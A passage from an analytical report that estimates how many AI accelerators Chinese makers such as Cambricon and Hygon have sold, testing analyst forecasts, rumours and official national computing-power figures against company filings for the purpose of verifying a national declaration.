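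Cambricon had won nearly all of its large cluster contracts in public tenders, but it had negotiated privately with every large card buyer listed in the 2022 reply. When it switched from clusters to cards, most of its sales therefore stopped appearing in tender records. Local governments may still have bought its chips after 2023, but probably in servers sold by another company.

### Carriers, banks and research institutes

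Cambricon says telecom carriers, banks and other financial firms, and internet companies used its products on a large scale in 2025. China's three main carriers are state-owned and buy much of their equipment through published tenders, so some of the four new customers could be carriers or server makers that supply them.

It is hard to see how much of Cambricon's revenue came from companies under the same state asset-management body, because its report counts them as separate customers. The central government's body oversees all three carriers. In the extreme case, all four new customers could be under that body, which would mean that companies it oversees provided 70 percent of Cambricon's revenue. The report would not show this.

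Carrier tenders could be particularly useful for Hygon, which publishes neither the price nor the number of its DCUs. Take an invented example in which a carrier pays 500 million yuan, including tax, for 1,000 servers with eight DCUs each:

*500 million ÷ 1.13 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 55,300 yuan per DCU, including its share of the server*

If a complete server costs 38 percent more than the chips inside it, as in the H100 estimate, a bare DCU costs about 40,000 yuan. At that price, Hygon sold between 74,000 and 296,000 DCUs from 2023 to 2025, depending on how much of its revenue came from DCUs. Without this price estimate, the range was 49,000 to 591,000.

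Tenders can also show that an estimate of a chip maker's sales is too low. If an analyst estimated that Hygon had sold 50,000 DCUs but carriers had taken delivery of 60,000, the estimate would be too low. A tender total below the estimate wouldn't show that the estimate was too high, because tenders cover only some buyers. Awards also need to be checked against deliveries, since a buyer may order less than a framework contract's maximum or cancel part of the purchase.

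Research institutes were minor customers in the years when Cambricon named its customers. A brain research centre in Shanghai spent 8 million yuan on cluster equipment in 2019, and a computing institute in Shandong spent 3.5 million in 2021. The named customers for data-centre products between 2019 and September 2022 include no banks. Banks may have bought through server makers or become significant customers only later.

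Government policy helps explain why state buyers choose Chinese chips. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026) attributes Cambricon's growth partly to China's push to rely less on foreign AI chips. Cambricon's 2025 prospectus cites a 2024 decision by the Communist Party's Central Committee that calls for China to control its own supply chains in integrated circuits and other industries.

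Government purchasing lists and instructions to buy domestic chips are evidence of demand, but they do not show how many chips were bought. A list of approved products shows what an office may buy, and an instruction may apply only to new projects. A state company that buys Chinese accelerators mainly to comply with an instruction may also leave some of them idle, and an inspector who looked for accelerators by their electricity use could miss the idle ones.

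### Sales between related companies

Hygon's customers include server makers with close ties to it. The best known is Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder. A sale from Hygon to Sugon counts as a sale in both companies' accounts because Sugon's stake is too small for the two to combine their figures. Chips recorded as sold may therefore still be in a Sugon warehouse.

Related companies can also agree on a price that an outside buyer would not get. If Hygon sold DCUs to Sugon for 30,000 yuan each, an analyst who divided the revenue by an assumed market price of 40,000 yuan would miss a quarter of the chips. A large related buyer could help its supplier's results by buying extra chips near the end of the year, which would move sales from the next year into the current one.

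Since both companies are listed, an analyst can compare what Hygon reports selling to Sugon with what Sugon reports buying from Hygon. Matching figures would make invented sales less likely but wouldn't rule them out, because related companies can coordinate their books. Both figures would combine DCUs and CPUs.

Cambricon is also connected to Sugon through Zhongke Suanyuan, an asset-management company tied to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhongke Suanyuan owned 15.7 percent of Cambricon in March 2025, and Cambricon's 2022 reply lists it as Sugon's main shareholder. Cambricon reports no sales to related parties among its top five customers in 2024 or 2025. If it classes Sugon as a related party, Sugon can't have been one of the five in either year.

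### One supplier with 55 percent

Although Cambricon's customer base has become less concentrated, a few suppliers now account for more of its purchases. Its largest supplier provided 22 percent of purchases in 2024 and 55 percent in 2025, while the top five suppliers' share rose from 58 to 75 percent.

Cambricon's 2025 report lists its fourth- and fifth-largest suppliers as new to the top five, which implies that the largest was already in the top five in 2024. That supplier sold Cambricon at most 715 million yuan of goods in 2024 and 4,198 million in 2025, so its sales to the company grew at least 5.8-fold.

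SMIC is an obvious candidate, since Epoch AI says it makes Cambricon's chips. But 4,198 million yuan is about $580 million, enough for 58,000 advanced wafers at $10,000 each. Cambricon needed about 7,100 wafers for the chips it finished in 2025, according to the rough estimate from its unit table. Stockpiling, a lower yield or a higher wafer price could explain some of the difference.

SMIC's own accounts make the match look even odder. Its largest customer spent about $746 million in 2025. If Cambricon spent $580 million at SMIC, it bought more than three quarters as much as that customer, although analysts think Huawei uses many times more advanced wafers than Cambricon. Either Huawei buys under several names, or some or all of what Cambricon buys from its largest supplier is something other than wafers, such as memory. An analyst who knew the supplier's name could tell whether Cambricon's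 spending pointed to more dies or more memory.

### Counting the same chip several times

Buyers' records are useful for locating chips, but adding them to sellers' records inflates the total. Suppose Cambricon sells 8,000 Siyuan 590s to a server maker. The server maker installs them in 1,000 servers and sells those to a data-centre operator, which rents them to an internet company:

| Company | What it might report | Cards |
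|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 8,000 cards sold | 8,000 |
| Server maker | 1,000 AI servers sold | 8,000 |
| Data-centre operator | 2.8 EFLOPS of new capacity | 8,000 |
| Internet company | A cluster of 8,000 cards | 8,000 |

An EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS, and the operator's figure uses the 16-bit speed attributed to the 590. Converting all four reports into cards and adding them would give a mistaken total of 32,000. The mistake is easy to make because the companies use different units and may publish months apart.

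Adding up the companies' revenue also counts the same cards more than once. If the card maker sells each card for 58,800 yuan and the server maker sells complete servers for 38 percent more per card, the two companies together report about 140,000 yuan of revenue per card. Dividing that by the price of a card gives 2.4 cards for every actual card.

Cambricon lists server makers as suppliers as well as customers, because it needs their machines for the complete servers and clusters it sells. If it sold cards to a server maker, bought them back inside finished servers and sold those to a city, it might record revenue from the same cards twice. Accounting rules may require it to treat the first transaction as outsourced assembly instead of a sale, but an outsider can't check this without the contracts.

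Customer lists can also mislead when a company rents out its chips. Intellifusion, which makes AI chips and rents out computing power, earned 37 percent of its 2025 revenue from one customer. In its reply to the exchange, Intellifusion (2026) says that this customer buys computing services. Intellifusion keeps the hardware, so an inspector who used its customer list to find the chips would go to the wrong company.

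Intellifusion's reply also shows that high concentration is common among companies that sell computing hardware or services:

| Company | Share of revenue from the top five customers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Range Intelligent, a data-centre operator | 95.5% |
| Cambricon | 88.7% |
| Intellifusion | 74.1% |
| CloudWalk, an AI software company | 66.2% |

Under the CSRC guideline that Intellifusion cites, a company depends heavily on one customer if that customer provides more than half of its revenue. Cambricon's largest customer provided far more than half of its revenue in 2024 and well under half in 2025. But if Cambricon's new customers were intermediaries for one large user, it could still depend on that user just as much.

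The safest way to avoid double counting is to count each chip once, when its maker first sells it or puts it to use, and use later records only to trace where it went. Serial numbers would make this simple, but published accounts don't include them.

### Buyers that leave no public trace

How much an outsider can learn about a purchase depends mostly on the type of buyer:

| Buyer | Public record | What is usually missing |
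|---|---|---|
| Local-government computing centre | Tender and award | Number of cards, if the equipment list is not public |
| State telecom carrier | Tender and award, often to a server maker | Deliveries, and sometimes the chip model |
| Listed internet company | Total capital spending | Spending on each type of chip |
| Private internet company, such as ByteDance | None required | Everything except press reports |
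| Small reseller | Its name, if a supplier discloses it | The final user |
| Military or security body | None | Everything |

A private company's purchases can be larger than any city's and still be less well documented. Kunshan's 450 million yuan purchase is on record with the buyer, the seller and the year. Cambricon's accounts don't name the customer that spent 930 million yuan in 2024, and if it was ByteDance, it had no duty to publish accounts of its own.

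Small resellers make chips hard to trace. When a reseller splits a shipment between several buyers that don't publish accounts, its private invoices are the only record of where the chips went. Some of the sales that Cambricon reports as direct may have been to resellers like this.

Military and security bodies are the hardest buyers to trace because secrecy rules forbid listed companies from disclosing classified sales. These buyers could also order through a server maker, and the chip maker might then not know who would use its chips. The chip maker would normally still include the sale in its revenue and unit table. An inspector could therefore see that the chips existed, but would need the server maker's delivery records to find out where they went.

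## How analysts have read the revenue jumps since 2024

Most large buyers of Chinese accelerators leave no public record of their purchases, so analysts have relied mainly on the makers' quarterly revenue. Cambricon has drawn the most attention because its revenue has grown so fast. The unit table in its 2025 annual report implies sales of about 25,000 data-centre chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, figures that can be used to check earlier inferences by investors, brokers and researchers.

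### The fourteenfold quarter

Cambricon made its first quarterly profit in late 2024. Yeo and Li (2025), in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*, call it China's best-performing stock of that year and attribute the rise to investors' enthusiasm about government support for local technology. The company's accounts showed little revenue for most of the year. Later growth rates imply that it took in only 121 million yuan in the third quarter and 989 million in the fourth, which was 84 percent of the year's revenue. At the 2024 average price, the fourth-quarter revenue corresponds to about 21,000 of the 25,000 chips it sold that year.

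This made the growth rates of 2025 spectacular but not very informative:

| Quarter | Revenue, million yuan | Change on a year earlier | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,727 | +1,330% | −2% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,890 | +91% | +9% |
| January to March 2026 | 2,885 | +160% | +53% |
| April to June 2026 | 3,111 | +76% | +8% |
| July to September 2026 | 3,531 | +104% | +14% |

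In October 2025, headlines reported a 14-fold year-on-year rise in Cambricon's quarterly revenue, although revenue had fallen slightly since the previous quarter. Three months later, year-on-year growth had fallen to 91 percent, even though revenue had gone up. Cambricon's business had changed little in between. The growth rate fell because revenue was now being compared with a strong quarter of 2024 instead of a very weak one.

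Estimates of Cambricon's chip shipments varied widely. Smith (2025), in *'The Nvidia of China' says revenue spiked 14X last quarter*, put 2024 shipments at just over 10,000 and cited analysts who thought the company could deliver 80,000 in 2025 and perhaps twice that in 2026. According to Wccftech, Goldman Sachs expected 145,000 in 2025.

| Estimate | Chips | Compared with the count from the unit table |
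|---|---|---|
| 2024, given by Smith | just over 10,000 | about 60% too low |
| 2025, analysts cited by Smith | 80,000 | 27% too low |
| 2025, Goldman Sachs | 145,000 | 32% too high |

The price alone could explain Goldman's error. At the 2024 average of 46,600 yuan per chip, 145,000 chips would bring in 6.8 billion yuan, close to the 6.5 billion Cambricon earned in 2025. But revenue per chip rose by about a quarter that year, so the same revenue came from fewer chips.

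The estimate of 80,000 chips seems to be based on supply, since Smith mentions low yields and limited capacity. It was already hard to reconcile with Cambricon's accounts in October 2025. The company's revenue for the first nine months was 4,607 million yuan, equivalent to 78,000 chips at the 2025 average price, with a quarter of the year still left.

Brokers' share-price targets depend on the same guesses about chip shipments, so citing them as evidence of rising shipments is circular. Tiger Brokers' *Goldman Sachs Raises Cambricon Technologies Target Price to 1835 Yuan* reports that in Goldman's alternative scenarios, the target was 3,934 yuan if shipments reached 3.5 million chips in 2030 and 1,211 yuan if they grew more slowly.

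Cambricon's own revenue guidance for 2025 was more accurate than at least one broker's forecast. In June 2025 First Shanghai, a Hong Kong broker, predicted revenue of 8.4 billion yuan for the year, which was 30 percent too high. In late August, after its share price had more than doubled in a month, Cambricon told investors to expect 5 to 7 billion yuan. It also warned that its share price, at more than 5,000 times earnings, might be detached from fundamentals, as Xu Wei reported in *Cambricon’s Shares Tumble After Chinese AI Chip Firm Flags Risks*. The shares fell 6 percent the next day.

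### The first annual profit and slower growth

Cambricon's annual report of March 2026 confirmed its first annual profit, 2.06 billion yuan. In *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026), the broker Huatai said the results were broadly in line with its forecasts and took the growing inventory as a sign that the company could supply more chips. At the end of April, first-quarter figures sent the shares up 20 percent in a day, the exchange's daily limit.

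Cambricon's shares peaked on 30 June, when it became the first STAR Market company worth more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Zheng (2026) in *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*. The company later reported that revenue had grown by only 8 percent between the first and second quarters. By 23 October the shares had lost 37 percent, even though third-quarter revenue set another record, Zheng reported in *Cambricon's Revenue and Profit Both Double in the First Three Quarters* (2026). Investors had expected much more than the company delivered, so the fall in the share price is not evidence that it sold fewer chips.

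### Rumours and denials

Between filings, investors traded on rumours, and Cambricon responded to several of them:

| Date | Rumour | Cambricon's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Large orders for substrates (the boards beneath packaged chips), revenue forecasts, new products and customers | False and misleading |
| 28 August 2025 | New products on the way | No plan to launch any |
| 4 December 2025 | 500,000 accelerators in 2026 | False information about products, customers, supply and capacity |
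| 3 February 2026 | Revenue guidance of 20 billion yuan for 2026, given at a small meeting | No such meeting and no guidance |
| 26 October 2026 | More than 1 million chips in 2027 | Never told investors this |

The first response comes from a Cambricon notice to the exchange, and the second from The Standard's *Cambricon Technologies alerts investors of risks after share price surge*. None of the responses included a corrected number of chips, and some denied less than they seem to. In October 2026, Cambricon denied ever having given investors the figure (Ke 2026, *Chip Shipments of Over 1 Million Next Year?*). Its chairman, Chen Tianshi, did not say how many chips it would ship. Similarly, a company can truthfully say it has no plan to launch a product that it is still testing. By December 2025, the market research firm TrendForce was describing the Siyuan 690 as in testing.

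*Cambricon Denies Rumor of Below-Expected Revenue Guidance* (Zheng, 2026) says the company's shares fell by 9 percent because of a February rumour that it would guide for revenue of 20 billion yuan, well below the 30 to 50 billion that the market expected. Huatai (2026) attributed the drop to worries about Nvidia H200 exports and domestic competition, and raised its own profit forecasts. Even the rumoured figure was far too optimistic, since Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only 9.5 billion yuan.

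At the 2025 price, 30 billion yuan corresponds to about 510,000 chips, so the market may still have believed the 500,000 figure that Cambricon had denied two months earlier. The figure did keep appearing after the denial. Tom's Hardware, in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*, wrote that Cambricon expected to sell more than 500,000 units, and Peddie (2026), in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*, still presented it as the company's target in November. Epoch AI lists it next to its own counts for 2024 and 2025, labels it as a target, and attributes it to Bloomberg.

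### Five explanations for a revenue jump

A jump in revenue can mean that a maker sold more chips, but there are at least four other explanations. Each should leave a different trace in the accounts:

| Explanation | Where it should show up | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Units sold; packaging and testing costs | Once a year |
| Higher prices for the same chips | Gross margin rises | Every quarter |
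| More expensive models | Revenue and cost per unit both rise | Once a year |
| Whole servers or clusters in place of cards | Revenue by product line; gross margin usually falls | Product lines mainly once a year, margin every quarter |
| Deliveries brought forward | Receivables rise, then revenue falls | Every quarter, with a delay |

For 2025 as a whole, the first explanation accounts for most of the growth. Cambricon's data-centre revenue rose 5.6-fold, which breaks down into 4.4 times as many chips and 1.26 times as much revenue per chip.

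No unit table is available yet for 2026, so estimates of chip sales have to rely more on the gross margin. Huatai's figures imply a margin of 54.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and the business outlet Shudushe gives 59 percent for the same quarter of 2026. If a chip cost the same to make in both quarters, its price rose by about 12 percent. Revenue rose by 104 percent, so the number of chips sold would have risen by 83 percent. If the cost per chip also went up, the price rose more and the number of chips sold rose less.

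Cambricon's margin can't be used to tell whether it sold more chips or more expensive ones. If the Siyuan 690 costs 50 percent more to make than the 590 and sells for 50 percent more, a complete switch to the 690 would raise revenue per chip by half without changing the margin. Cambricon says in its October 2026 notice on recent operations that its margin remains high and stable, which fits either explanation. At the October briefing, investors asked Chen about production and sales of the 690, but he gave no figures.

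Servers and clusters caused the largest misreading, before the boom. Liu (2024), an analyst at Guohai Securities, reports in *A Global AI Chip Pioneer with Several Drivers of Growth* that Cambricon's clusters brought in 605 million yuan in 2023, mainly from computing centres in Taizhou and Shenyang. These sales stopped in 2024, but Cambricon's total revenue still grew by 66 percent that year. An analyst who took this as the growth in card sales would have missed that revenue from cards and servers grew nearly thirteenfold, though some of the 2023 clusters also contained Cambricon's cards.

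Of the explanations for a revenue jump, early deliveries are the hardest to test at the time. Customers stocking up could have caused the jump in late 2024, but revenue rose again in the next quarter, so Cambricon had probably not brought those sales forward from 2025. It is less clear whether early deliveries raised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Zheng notes that receivables, the money customers owed Cambricon, rose by 322 percent between June and September, to 938 million yuan. The increase equals about 630 million yuan of sales before tax. If Cambricon had made those sales a quarter later, its third-quarter revenue would have been 2.9 billion yuan, lower than in the second quarter.

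Receivables were 7 percent of quarterly revenue in June, 27 percent in September and 35 percent at the end of 2025. June seems to be the unusual quarter, not September, so the rise between them does not look like a worrying sign. A weak fourth quarter would strengthen the case for early deliveries.

Peddie treats Cambricon's third-quarter operating cash flow of minus 84 million yuan as another warning. The figure is weaker evidence about sales, because the company was also spending heavily on materials.

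Reports of large orders are a poor substitute for any of these lines. Peddie cites a Caixin report that ByteDance had ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance. At the 2025 price, the order would be worth 11.8 billion yuan, nearly twice Cambricon's revenue that year. But Cambricon's balance sheet shows only 0.6 million yuan in advance payments from all customers at the end of 2025. The order may be real, but ByteDance had paid almost nothing for chips it had yet to receive.

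### Checking the 500,000-chip target

Wallstreetcn's *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double* (2025) describes a plan, reported by Bloomberg in December 2025, to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s. At least 200,000 would be other models, presumably older or cheaper ones. The broker Bernstein upgraded the company's shares on the day of the report.

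TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) expected competition for SMIC's N+2 capacity to limit Cambricon's growth. Cambricon uses that process for its 590, and Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller designers use it for their best chips. TrendForce also thought mass production of Cambricon's 690 might slip to the second half of 2026.

TrendForce puts yields near 20 percent on N+3 and N+4, the processes after N+2. It calls N+2 the domestic process with the highest yield but gives no figure for it. Peddie also gives 20 percent, but for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity, which would include N+2.

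The revenue so far supports the sceptics. Nine-month revenue implies about 120,000 to 160,000 chips, or 24 to 32 percent of the target. In July 2026 Cambricon set a revenue target of at least 13.5 billion yuan for the year in a plan to award shares to staff. Just meeting that minimum would mean 170,000 to 230,000 chips at average prices of 58,800 to 80,000 yuan.

Selling 500,000 chips for 13.5 billion yuan would mean an average price of 27,000 yuan. That is about what it cost Cambricon to make a 590 in 2025, so the price would be inconsistent with its gross margin of more than 50 percent. At the 2025 price, the 300,000 advanced chips alone would bring in 17.6 billion yuan.

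The same arithmetic can be applied to the revenue forecasts for 2026:

| Source | Date | Revenue in 2026, million yuan | Needed in the fourth quarter | Chips at 58,800 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Shanghai | June 2025 | 13,483 | 3,957 | 229,000 |
| Cambricon's staff share plan | July 2026 | at least 13,500 | 3,974 | 230,000 |
| Donghai Securities, cited by Wallstreetcn | 2025 | 13,870 | 4,344 | 236,000 |
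| Huatai | March 2026 | 16,900 | 7,374 | 287,000 |
| Rumoured guidance | February 2026 | 20,000 | 10,474 | 340,000 |
| Market expectations | February 2026 | 30,000 to 50,000 | 20,474 to 40,474 | 510,000 to 850,000 |

Cambricon's revenue was 3,531 million yuan in the third quarter, so the first three figures are achievable, while Huatai's would require revenue to double in three months. First Shanghai's forecast is the oldest and may be the closest, but partly by luck, because its two errors partly offset each other. The firm overestimated 2025 revenue by 30 percent and then assumed growth of only 60 percent in 2026, when Cambricon is on course to double its revenue.

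Revenue targets in employee share plans are usually easier to reach than forecasts, because a company wants its employees to earn their shares. Guosen Securities (2025) describes an earlier Cambricon plan that required 2.6 billion yuan of revenue for 2024 and 2025 together, and the company's revenue was nearly three times that. The 2026 target looks harder to reach, because Cambricon announced it after half the year was over, and meeting it would take 13 percent growth in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

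Cambricon's later targets are cumulative revenue of at least 40.5 billion yuan by the end of 2027 and 100 billion by the end of 2028. If it only just meets each target, it will earn 27 billion in 2027 and 59.5 billion in 2028, which would equal about 460,000 and 1 million chips at the 2025 price. The denied rumours of 500,000 chips in 2026 and 1 million in 2027 therefore roughly match the company's own targets for one year later. That could be a coincidence, especially since newer chips will probably cost more.

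### Why industry totals disagree

Several research firms publish combined totals for all Chinese makers. Peddie cites IDC figures, reported by Reuters, of 1.65 million AI GPUs delivered by Chinese makers in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts 2.123 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" for 2026, up 136 percent from 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, or about 55 percent of IDC's figure.

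Part of the gap probably comes from the words "high-end". But leaving out the smaller makers' weaker chips can't explain all of it. Tom's Hardware gives these shipments for 2025, which match the IDC figures where Peddie repeats them:

| Maker | Chips shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 265,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | about 116,000 |
| Cambricon | about 116,000 |
| Others (by subtraction from 1.65 million) | about 341,000 |

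If DIGITIMES counted all 812,000 of Huawei's chips, it would have only 88,000 left for everyone else, fewer than Cambricon sold. It must therefore have excluded some of Huawei's chips or used a lower estimate of Huawei's output. Applying DIGITIMES's growth rate to IDC's total would wrongly give 3.9 million chips for 2026, almost twice DIGITIMES's own forecast.

The methods also differ. IDC's figure covers a completed year, while DIGITIMES's is a forecast, published in April 2026, that accounts for low yields, unstable memory supply and the appeal of Nvidia's software. TrendForce based its analysis of Cambricon on foundry capacity, which can show that a target is too ambitious without producing a total.

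IDC's figure for Cambricon, about 116,000 units, is very close to the 117,436 in the company's annual report, but the two may not cover the same chips. The annual report's figure includes several thousand edge chips. IDC may have counted these too, or it may have estimated data-centre chips separately and arrived at a figure about 5 percent higher than Epoch AI's.

IDC figures cited by Wei, Huang and Sun (2025) in *Overtaking Kweichow Moutai in Intraday Trading* show Chinese chips rising from 14 percent of China's data-centre accelerator cards in 2023 to 34.6 percent in 2024. Their share was still about 35 percent in the first half of 2025, even though Cambricon's revenue was 44 times what it had been a year earlier. The share reached 41 percent for the full year, and IDC expected 55 percent by 2027. Cambricon shipped only about 7 percent of the Chinese-made chips in 2025, so its revenue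 jumps are a poor guide to the national total.

### Testing the method on Nvidia

Epoch AI's revenue model for Nvidia estimated 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with the 3 million Jensen Huang disclosed, and 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with 4 million. The likely reasons for these errors show how a revenue-based count can go wrong.

Blackwell is a fairer test of Epoch AI's estimates than Hopper, because the Hopper count is not fully independent of Huang's disclosure, which was part of the reason Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025. The Hopper count is also more accurate than the revenue and price estimates behind it, because their differences from Huang's figures largely cancel out. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang said $100 billion, perhaps after rounding, but Epoch AI's model also uses a higher price per chip than Huang's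 figures imply.

Epoch AI says the Blackwell gap may exist because it assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, assumed prices that were too high, or overlooked sales of cheaper Blackwell versions. At the prices it assumed, moving about $9 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would correct the Hopper count and close half of the Blackwell gap. If the revenue split was right and only the price was wrong, the average Blackwell sold for about $33,000 instead of $39,000.

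The two errors nearly cancel out in the total chip count. But a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so the error in the mix of chips makes the total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents, about 7 percent too low.

Huang disclosed a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the figure meant 3 million chips. Anyone who took it as 6 million chips would have wrongly concluded that Epoch AI had missed more than half of them.

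A similar test is possible for Cambricon. Dividing its 2025 data-centre revenue by the reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, less value-added tax, gives 91,000 to 122,000 chips. The unit table's count of 110,000 falls inside this range, and both ends are within 17 percent of it. A revenue-based count can therefore be about as accurate as Epoch AI's count for Blackwell when a maker has one main product and a known market price. Hygon has neither one main product nor a known market price.

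## Testing a national declaration against the filings

An inspector checking a Chinese declaration would want a national total to compare it with. The most detailed public one comes from ChinaTalk, which in April 2026 put the accelerators made by Chinese firms at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Company filings support only a small part of that total:

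| Best public evidence | Makers | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit table in an annual report | Cambricon | 44,000 | 5% |
| Revenue or listing documents, plus assumptions | Hygon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren | 63,300 | 7% |
| Analysts' estimates and press reports | Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin | 797,100 | 88% |

Later figures suggest that some of these counts are out of date. Moore Threads had probably shipped two to three times as many chips by mid-2026 as ChinaTalk counts. TrendForce's *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025* (2026) gives the company's first-quarter revenue as 738 million yuan, which suggests that ChinaTalk's count was already only about half the true number in April.

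ChinaTalk's count for MetaX, 25,000 cards across all years, also looks too low. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports IDC figures that put MetaX at 4 percent of the 1.65 million Chinese cards shipped in 2025, or about 66,000. The same figures put Hygon at 5 percent, or about 82,000 cards. At 40,000 yuan each, those cards would account for 23 percent of Hygon's 2025 revenue, almost the same share that ChinaTalk's count implies at that price.

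At ChinaTalk's ratings, the updates look like this:

| Maker | ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | Updated | Updated to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 44,000 | 66,000–76,000 | September 2026 |
| Hygon | 26,600 | 40,000 | September 2026 |
| MetaX | 6,100 | 16,000 | December 2025 |
| Moore Threads | 3,750 | 7,400–11,000 | June 2026 |

These changes add roughly 50,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production alone at 880,000, a figure that cannot be checked against any Huawei filing.

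### China's official figure

The Chinese government publishes a national total of its own, which measures computing speed instead of counting chips. China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report described in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). This equals 1,590 EFLOPS. Xinhua's summary of the same report specifies 16-bit numbers, so the figure can be divided by the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.989 PFLOPS:

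*1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.61 million H100-equivalents*

ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.82 million chips inside China: the 904,000 domestic ones, about 460,000 legal imports and about 452,000 smuggled ones. That is 13 percent above the official figure, which seems close given how different the two methods are.

Timing may explain part of the gap, since ChinaTalk published its total more than three months after the end of 2025. The official figure for the end of March 2026 was 1,882 EFLOPS, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than ChinaTalk's total.

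### Why a match proves little

ChinaTalk's estimate is uncertain enough that many official figures would have matched it. If the errors in its three parts are independent, the 90 percent range for the total is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million, so any official figure from about 1,400 to 2,700 EFLOPS would have been consistent with it.

The official figure could also come from an incomplete count. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total is 1.36 million, 15 percent below the official figure and about as close to it as the total that includes them. The match is best if officials missed nearly half of the smuggled chips, or about 208,000 H100-equivalents.

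Changing the estimate of smuggled chips can double the gap between ChinaTalk's total and the official one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using the 660,000 figure raises ChinaTalk's total to 2.02 million, 26 percent above the official one.

Even the estimate for legal imports, the part ChinaTalk trusts most, is uncertain. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 accelerators of the model AMD designed for China, while IDC puts AMD's shipments there at roughly 160,000 cards in 2025 alone. IDC's figure may include other models. If all the extra cards were as fast as the ones ChinaTalk counts, they would add about 84,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's figure for all the listed Chinese makers.

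The analysts also share sources. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei and legal import figures from Epoch AI, and its smuggling estimate starts from one by CNAS. Epoch AI's smuggling model also draws on CNAS's work. An error in a shared source could push several totals in the same direction.

ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate from the demand side, by adding up the computing that Chinese AI services and training runs seem to need. The result was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which matches the supply-side total if that total includes the about 1 million that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. But ChinaTalk assumed that 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment. The estimate falls to 1.9 million at 30 percent and rises to 5.6 million at 10 percent. ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

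The official figure draws on different sources, but it has its own problems, the first of which is a change in number format. The National Data Administration's report for 2024 gave China's total computing power as 280 EFLOPS at 32 bits. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), 90 of those were for AI. Most of the apparent 18-fold growth from that 90 to the 1,590 of a year later probably comes from the switch to 16 bits. No single factor converts between the formats, because an H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, while the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, is only about three times faster.

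*China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the industry ministry's figure of 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025. In an earlier article, Gu cites a report by IDC and the server maker Inspur that put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, eight times the official 90. Sparsity could cause a further error. Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds assume sparsity, so an operator who copied them without halving them would double the computing power of every Nvidia chip counted.

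The later official figures come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and from Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *China's Intelligent Computing Power Reaches 2,592 EFLOPS*, whose growth rate also gives the figure for September 2025:

| Date | EFLOPS | H100-equivalents, if at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (calculated) | 1.07 million |
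| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The December figure is from the National Data Administration and the others are from the industry ministry, and the two sets don't always agree. For June 2026, the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a figure of 2.4 million PFLOPS (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10 percent more than the ministry's. The difference is about 217,000 H100-equivalents, twice ChinaTalk's figure for all the listed makers.

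The ministry's series also grew faster than the estimated supply of chips. It rose by 828 EFLOPS, or 837,000 H100-equivalents, in the six months to March 2026. Estimated supply from Huawei, Cambricon, five other Chinese makers and smugglers totalled about 960,000 H100-equivalents for the whole of 2025. Operators may have switched on many chips they had bought earlier, or analysts may have underestimated supply. Officials may also have started counting data centres they had missed.

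Some evidence suggests that the government is still learning how much computing capacity China has. Gao (2025), in *China Has Built More Than 100,000 High-Quality Datasets*, reports that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS in December 2025, or 54 percent of the official total. By the end of March it had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 percent, according to CGTN (2026). The platform's coverage grew by more than the national total did, so it must have added existing data centres as well as new ones. CGTN doesn't explain how officials count the other 28 percent, which is equivalent to about 516,000 H100s. An honest declaration could therefore be wrong by several hundred thousand H100-equivalents because the government lacks the data.

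### How large an omission would show

Suppose China declares its chips by maker, and an inspector compares each number with the public evidence. An omission is noticeable only if the declared number is below the lowest count that the evidence allows. If the central estimates are correct, these are the largest omissions that would go unnoticed:

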